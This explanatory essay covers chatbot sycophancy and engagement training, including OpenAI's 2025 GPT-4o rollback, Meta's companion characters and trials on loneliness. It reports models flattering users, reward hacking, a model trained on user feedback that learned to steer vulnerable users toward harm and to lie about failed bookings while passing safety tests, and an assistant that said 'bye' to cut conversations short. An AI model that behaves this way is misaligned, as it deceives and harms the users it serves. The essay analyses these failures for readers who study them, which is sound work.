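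The engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Experienced staff also talked with each candidate, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

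Accounts differ on how explicit this warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post of 2 May that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI had no pre-release test to measure sycophancy, although its written rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

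OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and happy users because some of its testers disliked it. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users posted examples of the chatbot's absurd praise over the weekend. Fortune reported that when one person said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot replied, "That's incredibly powerful." When another asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began switching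 ChatGPT back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times that OpenAI restored GG, the version from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024 instead. The Times account is more likely to be right, because the reporters spoke to employees and the account fits OpenAI's statement that it went back to "the previous" version.

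GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), and GG was one of those updates. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than older versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

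### How thumbs ratings weakened the main reward signal

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes this and the other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. In its post, OpenAI does not describe the primary signal or give the weight of each signal.

A new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one keeps giving the same scores, because training follows the total. Suppose someone asks about opening the soggy cereal café, and the model writes one candid response and one flattering response. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, then

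$$\text{total} = (1-w)\times\text{primary} + w\times\text{thumbs}$$

The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total, $w = 20\%$ | Total, $w = 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid response | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.74** | 0.65 |
| Flattering response | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.75** |

Training makes candid responses more likely when the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, but makes flattering ones more likely when it has 50%, even though the primary signal still scores the candid response higher. The ranking flips when the thumbs signal's weight, $w$, passes one-third, because the flattering response's lead on the thumbs signal is twice as large as the candid response's lead on the primary signal.

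Several changes that are harmless alone can also cross this threshold together. If engineers gave 20% of the weight to the thumbs signal and another 20% to a second signal with the same preference for pleasing answers, the flattering response would score higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this. OpenAI similarly reported that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the company's account, also highlights the risk of unexpected interactions when a company makes many changes at once. OpenAI saw some cases where the chatbot's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

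Thumbs ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate advice about a café long before they find out whether the café makes money. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted. The term fits, but it can suggest that the model found a loophole. The ratings seem to have fairly reflected what people liked in the moment, and the company made the mistake of giving them too much influence.

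Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using thumbs ratings this way for the first time, because it had collected them for years. However, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reported that OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on another kind of user feedback. According to a passage of the article quoted by ziyunli, ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their preferences. Staff called this "local user preference optimization".

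Early versions that relied heavily on this data did not do noticeably better on internal tests of subjects like science and reasoning. But GPT-4o was so popular that engineers kept using the data in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that too much of it could make the model unsafe. This may be why GG was sycophantic too. Withdrawing HH removed the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not the effects of earlier training on people's preferences.

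### Ratings in training and return visits in testing

OpenAI used people's behaviour both to train HH and to choose it over other candidates. The company has confirmed the first use, but for the second its post mentions only "usage patterns", which it doesn't define. The four employees made the more specific claim that people came back to HH more often.

Their claim is plausible. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by then the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they indicate that people find ChatGPT useful. None of this shows how much return visits influenced the decision to release HH.

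None of these accounts describes OpenAI training the model on return visits. Training can affect the wording of every reply, while an A/B test only lets a company choose among a few finished models. But the company makes that choice again with every update. If it always picks the model that users return to most often and builds the next version from it, the chatbot could become steadily harder to stop using, even if return visits are never used as a reward signal.

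The objection in Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model also applies to Wong's reasoning. Someone might return because ChatGPT solved their problem or because it told them they were brilliant, and the return rate would be the same in both cases.

The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update because it included thumbs ratings. OpenAI had just used such ratings in training, so the model would naturally do well on them. The automated evaluations did not measure sycophancy, so the people doing the vibe check were most likely to catch it.

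### Why OpenAI reversed so quickly

Facebook's managers also put a short-term metric ahead of warnings from staff, but they took much longer to reverse their decision. An employee warned in April 2019 that politicians were exploiting the angry reaction, and the company reduced the reaction's weight in the ranking to zero about a year and a half later. OpenAI began withdrawing HH three days after everyone had received it.

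Engineering does not explain the difference. A feed company can change a weight and affect the next feed it shows, but a trained habit stays in the model. "Once the model is finetuned to be sycophantic — it stays that way," the technology executive Mikhail Parakhin said, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*. The new system prompt could reduce the flattery, but OpenAI had to replace the whole model to undo HH's training.

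A better explanation is that people could see the problem. Readers could understand a screenshot of ridiculous praise on its own, and those who doubted it could ask ChatGPT a similar question. Facebook's users couldn't easily tell which posts they were seeing because of the ranking or what they would have seen without it.

The complaints do not prove that most people disliked HH. The A/B testers had liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's "most vocal users". People who enjoyed the compliments had little reason to post about them. But praise that is pleasant in one reply may become irritating after dozens, and a short test could miss that. OpenAI's two posts don't settle the question because they give no figures for ratings or use over that weekend.

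Public embarrassment also did more to remove extreme flattery than milder flattery. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, and the Times investigation linked ChatGPT's behaviour that spring and summer to mental-health crises among some users.

### Changes to the release process

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the A/B results were good;
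- test for sycophancy before release;
- give more weight to the judgement of staff who try out a model;
- let volunteers try some models early and give feedback;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Later models seem less sycophantic. OpenAI says that GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers have also found improvements. A study involving City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol was less prone to supporting users' possible delusions or making them overly dependent on it.

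Users still disagree about how much has changed. In an informal test for TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it replied, "I agree with part of that." In a new conversation she claimed the opposite, and it replied, "Broadly, yes." One such pair of exchanges can't show whether this was mild sycophancy or whether ChatGPT rated the second claim as better supported regardless of who made it.

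A less flattering model does not prove that the release process has improved. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 differently while still letting good A/B results overrule its testers. The promise will matter most when users strongly prefer a candidate model that the testers distrust.

The company has meanwhile had strong reasons to please users. In December 2025, two months after an internal memo set a target for growth in daily active users, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that these signals include one-click feedback. Using them had significantly raised daily active users, and Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on them. His instruction made OpenAI more dependent on the other checks it had promised in May, though it did not break those promises, because the company had never said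 it would stop training on people's reactions.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Public complaints had led the company to withdraw a sycophantic model in April, but in August they led it to bring one back, so OpenAI cannot count on users to object whenever a chatbot is too agreeable.

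Altman said in October that some users really loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others harm. He promised to keep it for paying adults. But in January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company explained that newer models offered similar warmth and more control over personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. If the percentage included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, then the share was higher among users who could.

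The announcement did not mention harm. But according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was hard to contain and that they preferred to move people to safer models. Low use would have made the move easier.

ChatGPT users can now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic the chatbot is. This choice is probably better evidence of what they want than a thumbs-up on a compliment, because they make it before the chatbot has praised them. They can still choose flattery that is bad for them.

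More than 20,000 people signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement. Some users tried to build their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI, however, continued to offer the model to software developers for use in their own products, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

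## Meta's companion models trained for engagement

OpenAI has not said how much return visits counted in its decision to release HH. Meta has been far more open about the chatbots in its AI Studio, where people create and share characters for others to talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how they repeatedly retrained the model behind these characters, with engagement as the stated goal. They contrast the characters with assistants like ChatGPT, whose makers aim mainly for knowledge, truthfulness and usefulness. Three of the researchers have since joined OpenAI or xAI.

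### The training loop

The team started from Llama 3.1, one of Meta's general-purpose language models. It made seven versions before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight more afterwards. Engagement measures what many people do over several days, so the researchers could not directly calculate how a small adjustment to the model would change it. Instead, they used conversations with the latest version to make the next one.

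Each cycle begins with a sample of real conversations. Software removes near-duplicates and anything that fails privacy or safety checks. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, because the researchers consider first impressions critical.

Trained annotators then compare possible replies in pairs and rank them by how engaging they are. Some annotators read existing conversations, while others chat with a character. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some of the weaker replies.

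The researchers train reward models on these rankings. If a reward model gives reply $y$ in conversation $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, it predicts that an annotator would prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two replies with equal scores have an even predicted chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance. By the end of 2024, the main reward model matched annotators' choices on about 75% of pairs from existing conversations, but on only 65% of pairs from live chats. The characters' main reward signal was therefore an imperfect prediction of what annotators thought would be engaging.

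The next step adds two models that predict user behaviour. One predicts whether a user would carry on the conversation within ten minutes ("continue"), and the other predicts whether they would give a thumbs-up. For each sampled conversation, the researchers generate several replies, rank them using the reward model and these two predictions, and keep the best one if it scores highly enough. They fine-tune Llama 3.1 on the replies they keep, together with safety data and other examples. A brief second stage trains the model to favour the better of two replies, mainly to fix urgent safety and style problems.

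Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. The model writes new replies to fixed excerpts from conversations, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Training scores only the next reply, so the model gets no direct reward for prolonging a conversation. The researchers list training over several turns as an open problem.

The choice of excerpts can unintentionally skew the product. When the team picked excerpts whose replies had the lowest average scores, role-play and romance appeared four times as often as they should have, because the reward model tended to score long conversations lower. The team switched to excerpts whose replies varied most in score.

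Nie and colleagues also kept the "continue" and thumbs-up signals out of reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on these ratings can learn to flatter. The researchers compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

A version that passes automated tests and a safety review goes into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

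### Engagement breadth and depth

The A/B test compares the two groups on two measures. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters. If $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 when person $i$ uses them on day $d$ and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ people over $D$ days

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}Y_{i,d}\right)$$

Depth is how much people use them, leaving out anyone who did not use them at all. If $S_i$ is person $i$'s total for the week, such as the number of messages they sent, then

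$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of people with } S_i > 0}$$

The example below uses four invented people. A real test would have different people in each group, but using the same four makes each model's effect easier to see.

| | Current model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 7 days, 70 messages | 7 days, 70 messages | 7 days, 70 messages |
| Beth | 3 days, 20 messages | 5 days, 26 messages | 3 days, 20 messages |
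| Carla | 1 day, 6 messages | 1 day, 6 messages | None |
| Dev | None | None | None |
| **Breadth** | **39%** | **46%** | **36%** |
| **Depth** | **32** | **34** | **45** |

Model X brings Beth back on two more days, which raises breadth by 18% and depth by 6%. Model Y drives Carla away and changes nothing else, yet depth rises by 41% because her six messages no longer lower the average. A gain in depth is therefore hard to interpret if breadth falls.

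### What the A/B tests found

The "win rates" below show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. The researchers calculated them separately for conversations with users and conversations with Meta's testers and contractors.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
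| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. For four of those (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both gains were statistically significant. They write that seven versions improved both, but seven is the number that improved on each measure separately, because V8 slipped on breadth and V12 on depth.

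These gains are still large. If each one had lasted and built on the one before, the eight versions would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. Kundu reports in *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* that Meta's largest update yet to the ranking of Instagram's short videos raised the number of sessions by 0.15%. The characters were a new product with obvious faults to fix, so they had more room to improve. A week is also a short test, because early gains can reverse, as they did when Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking, and some of the interest in a new model may be due to novelty.

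V12 had the highest win rate of any version on users' conversations, but breadth barely changed and depth fell. The researchers concluded that training had pushed V12 towards replies that the reward model overrated. They decided that win rates should stay below 65% from then on, ideally around 60%.

They write that later versions kept to this limit, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' conversations and the largest gain in breadth. V11 also did well with a rate above 65%. Disagreement between the two win rates may be a better warning sign, since they were 27 points apart for V12 and 11 points apart for V14. One bad version is too little evidence for either rule, especially as V12's loss of depth was only just statistically significant.

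### No measure of wellbeing

Nie and colleagues do not report measuring any wellbeing outcome. They mention wellbeing as a topic of conversations with the characters, but give no data on users' loneliness, mood or sleep, or on whether people chatted for longer than they had meant to. The closest measures are thumbs ratings and written feedback on single replies.

The share of the characters' replies that a language model judged positive in sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. This does not show that users were happier, and a character can become more positive by agreeing with everything. The detailed figures run from 47.3% for V1 to 63.0% for V8, so they do not cover the versions with the biggest engagement gains.

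Some of the other changes probably helped people. Characters broke their creators' instructions in 26.6% of test replies in V2 and 5.8% in V8. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15. But breadth and depth could rise whether conversations became more valuable or only harder to stop, as session length can in Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model.

Averages also don't show which users are using the characters more. If 2% of active users sent four times as many messages as before and everyone else sent the same number, depth would rise by about 6%, which is more than V15 gained. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the published averages aren't enough to rule it out.

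The A/B test caught a version whose reward scores had stopped tracking engagement. Meta would need another measure, such as satisfaction surveys like YouTube's, to detect when engagement no longer served users' interests.

### How quickly feeds and chatbots adapt

If someone lingers on three cooking videos, a feed can offer more cooking on the next screen. It shows

$$\text{post} = \arg\max_{j \in C}\; s(j, h)$$

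where $C$ is the set of candidate posts, $h$ is the user's history up to that moment, and $s$ is the predicted engagement score. The history changes with every swipe, even if the company does not retrain the ranking model for weeks.

A chatbot's reply, in contrast, comes from

$$\text{reply} \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c, m)$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is anything the product remembers about the user, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which stay fixed until the next version. Meta made 15 versions in about 15 months, with an average of 27 days between releases. A user's reaction to a reply could affect the model only weeks later, combined with many other users' reactions, and each new version served everyone.

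Meta has good reason to speed this up. In one test, training a model on excerpts from conversations with the latest version led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training the same model on excerpts from conversations with older versions. Reward models also become outdated quickly. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 62% of pairs in a batch from late December. Adding that batch to the training data raised agreement to 74%.

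Feeds are also showing newer content. Facebook was showing over 25% more same-day videos at the end of 2025 than a quarter earlier, according to Meta's *2026* (2026). Kundu reports that by mid-2026, more than half of the content Instagram recommended was less than a day old.

A fixed model can still adapt to a user within a conversation, because each reply depends on what came before. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, so using them could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, as the model copied and exaggerated the style of earlier messages. But copying a user's style is different from choosing a reply because it will keep them there. The feed in the first formula selects content for that purpose every time it loads, whereas Meta's characters rely on habits from training.

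A chatbot company can also score replies while the user waits. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this on Chai, an app for talking to fictional characters and virtual friends. They trained a small reward model on signals such as whether users sent another message after a reply. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted several replies, four in one set of tests, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. This applies feed ranking to text the chatbot has just written. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The underlying model was weak even for its time, so better replies were easy to find, and a stronger model might gain less.

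### Memory and personas

Chai's reward model used only the recent conversation. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can adapt to a person over months, and researchers have begun to use such knowledge of users in training. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) took users' histories from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and had a language model summarize each one as a "persona", such as someone who likes answers with statistics. A reward model then scored 64 possible replies to each request, taking the persona into account, so the same reply could score well for one user and badly for another. The chatbot is also given the persona when it answers, so its behaviour can change as soon as the persona does, without retraining.

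People's tastes differ enough to make this worthwhile. Of 5,000 users in the collection, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% expansive ones, so any single default would disappoint many people. The method did better than standard training at personalization and following instructions. Jin and colleagues did not try to increase engagement, and their reward model came from earlier work on general response quality. But the method does not depend on that reward model. If a company used one that rewarded engagement instead, the chatbot would learn what keeps each kind of person talking.

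### Models that learn whom to target

A single model trained for everyone may still treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they felt tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most of them rated sound advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in to the temptation.

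The model learned to encourage the susceptible 2% of users and to advise the rest properly. It told the two groups apart by their descriptions, which hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. It learned the same behavior when the descriptions had no such hint but differed in some other way.

A simplified example shows why the group's small size was no protection. Suppose a reply earns one point if the user likes it and zero otherwise.

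| Strategy | Points from 98 ordinary users | Points from 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A different reply for each group | 98 | 2 | 100 |

Targeting earns the most points no matter how small the second group is, as long as the model can recognize that group. The targeting was also hard to detect, because the model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

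The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce this strategy, but not how often they would do so with real people. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice, and each therapy conversation lasted only one reply. They argue that a small minority of real users would plausibly do the same, which seems a modest assumption.

Meta's characters have some protection because their main reward comes from annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. The protection is incomplete because Meta still selects fine-tuning examples partly by users' predicted behaviour, and an annotator looking for the more engaging reply may not choose the one that is better for a vulnerable user.

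Another team at Meta trained directly on real people's reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, cite recommendation systems, including YouTube's, as inspiration. They built a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta AI, the company's assistant, would get a heart, or "love", reaction. They chose this reaction partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. They then trained three versions with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only how much the predicted hearts counted.

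| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts came from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart to begin with, so the 28% increase meant roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

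People often give a heart when they are saying goodbye, so the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on users' reactions can therefore make a chatbot try to end conversations early. The researchers treated this as a fault and noted that hearts mainly capture a positive tone.

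Han and colleagues did not test whether their model treated susceptible users differently. Their reward model sometimes penalized the assistant for properly refusing a request, since people rarely give hearts to refusals. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this.

### Choosing posts and composing replies

A feed can only select from existing posts, whereas each round of training changes what a chatbot tends to write. If the engagement scores of posts and replies follow the same bell curve, the best of 300 posts would be about 2.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of four draft replies only about 1.0 above. But if each round of training made the typical reply as engaging as the best of four drafts from the round before, the typical reply would score higher than the best post after three rounds.

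Progress is less smooth in practice. V12 showed that scores can rise even when engagement does not, and the penalty for drifting limits how far the model moves in each cycle. The posts available to a feed can also become more engaging, as they did when publishers and parties adapted to Facebook's ranking, but a feed company has to wait for others to change what they post. Meta can change what its characters write without waiting for anyone else.

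Meta can also add new kinds of reply. Starting with V10, the researchers trained the model to send pictures users hadn't asked for when these might enliven a conversation. They describe this as the main reason for V10's 2.1% gain in breadth, though they made other improvements at the same time.

AI Studio users still have some influence over the characters because they write the descriptions and instructions, and some of them presumably want an audience. As the model got better at following instructions, these creators gained more control over how their characters behave.

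Feeds and chatbots may also merge. Connor Hayes, a Meta vice-president, said in December 2024 that he expected AI characters to have profiles and share their own content, according to GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users — but maybe not like this*. A feed could then rank posts from characters that Meta had trained to be engaging.

A chatbot company can also retrain its model to change what it writes, whereas Facebook could demote an angry post but couldn't rewrite it. When Nie and colleagues noticed that characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, they added training examples and corrected the reward model's preference for English. The error rate on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. Meta could use similar methods to teach characters to let a conversation end naturally. That might reduce depth, so managers would have to be willing to release a version that did worse in the A/B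 test.

Behaviour that the reward signal favours is harder to train away. In some of Williams and colleagues' experiments, safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data but did little to stop the harmful therapy advice. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a scenario where the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed travel bookings had gone through. With the filter, the chatbot stopped lying about the bookings and began talking people out of their trips instead. Williams and colleagues recommend checking a model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which outsiders can't do without the company's data.

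## One-to-one conversation and emotional attachment

Meta's published tests of its characters measured how much people talked to them, but not how those people fared. Other researchers have used surveys, chat logs and randomized trials to study how chatbot users fare. Most looked at ChatGPT or at companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner.

On a social media feed like Instagram, a teenager sees her classmates' photos, counts the likes on hers, and reads strangers' arguments. A chatbot instead answers her at any hour, usually agrees with her, and writes as if it understood her.

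Feed companies compete for attention, the time and focus that a person gives a product. A chatbot can also inspire attachment, an emotional bond that leads someone to turn to it for comfort and miss it when it is gone. Measuring engagement in minutes can miss this bond. Someone can scroll through TikTok for three hours a day without caring about the app at all, while someone who talks to a companion chatbot for ten minutes each night might grieve if the company deleted it.

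### How common attachment is

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes a November 2024 survey in which OpenAI asked ChatGPT users about emotional attachment to the chatbot. Of the 4,076 people who answered, 2,333 came from a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT. The other 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, though power users were slightly more likely to. The answers may not represent voice users in general, because people could ignore the survey and it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, whereas voice mode had started out on phones.

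OpenAI also used software to check more than three million conversations for emotional signs, such as loneliness, affection or pet names. Among about 6,000 power users, most people almost never showed most of these signs. But the signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in over half of a few people's conversations. Over time, the signs mostly held steady or became rarer, but a small group showed more of them. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives was responsible.

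OpenAI had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so even one in a thousand would be 400,000 people. The research also left out users who said they were under 18, according to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. The research therefore provides little evidence about teenagers like those in the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI.

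### A month-long trial with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a randomized trial. They recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, but only 981 finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of daily task, making nine conditions. The versions were text, a voice with an engaging personality, and a voice with a more distant, professional one. Some people got personal topics, such as a treasured memory, some got practical ones, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

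At the end of the month, participants were less lonely on average but socialized less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there is no way to know whether either change would have happened without it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effects of the assigned conditions in its revised account of the trial. In the initial results, people who used the two voice versions reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT. But this adjustment can mislead, because people decided how long to talk after they were assigned a version. If the engaging voice drew lonely people into longer conversations, voice users and text users with equal minutes would differ in how lonely they were to begin with.

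The trial could have missed small effects. With about 327 people per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, or perhaps 0.13 if starting scores predicted most of the variation in final scores. The experiments on quitting Facebook and Instagram found effects smaller than either figure.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialized less, and the heaviest users also became more dependent on it. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomized the version of ChatGPT and the task but not the time people spent. Someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week, for example, might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't account for this, because the friend left later.

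Among the top tenth of users by time, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task, which suggests that design may affect how much people talk. Since assignment was random, a large lead for this condition would be good evidence that it made people talk for longer. But the top tenth was only about 98 people, with about 11 expected from each condition if the conditions made no difference, so a lead of a few people would be weak evidence.

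### Trials that changed how much people used AI

Researchers have to randomize chatbot use itself to learn whether it makes people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. With 12,365 participants, this is by far the largest of these trials.

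They nevertheless rated their conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group rated its own (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). A company that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could have counted this as a success.

The chatbot may not be the only cause of the harm. Asking someone to discuss their personal life every day could make them dwell on their problems, whoever or whatever they talked to. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might keep a person ruminating for longer and make them less inclined to call someone or go out.

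UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 296 first-semester university students messaged a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

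In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants on participants' computers. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but didn't work significantly more or less.

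About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not for company, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. If this explains the result, a chatbot can increase loneliness without anyone becoming attached to it, by replacing the small requests for help that people make of each other. Making the chatbot less warm would not fix this, because the harm would come from its convenience.

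As in the experiments on quitting Facebook, people's expectations may explain part of the benefit. The researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotional state. The benefit also did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day, though one might expect it to if the AI was causing the loneliness. The benefit was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer overall.

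Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence, because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey but only 66% of the one-day group did, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

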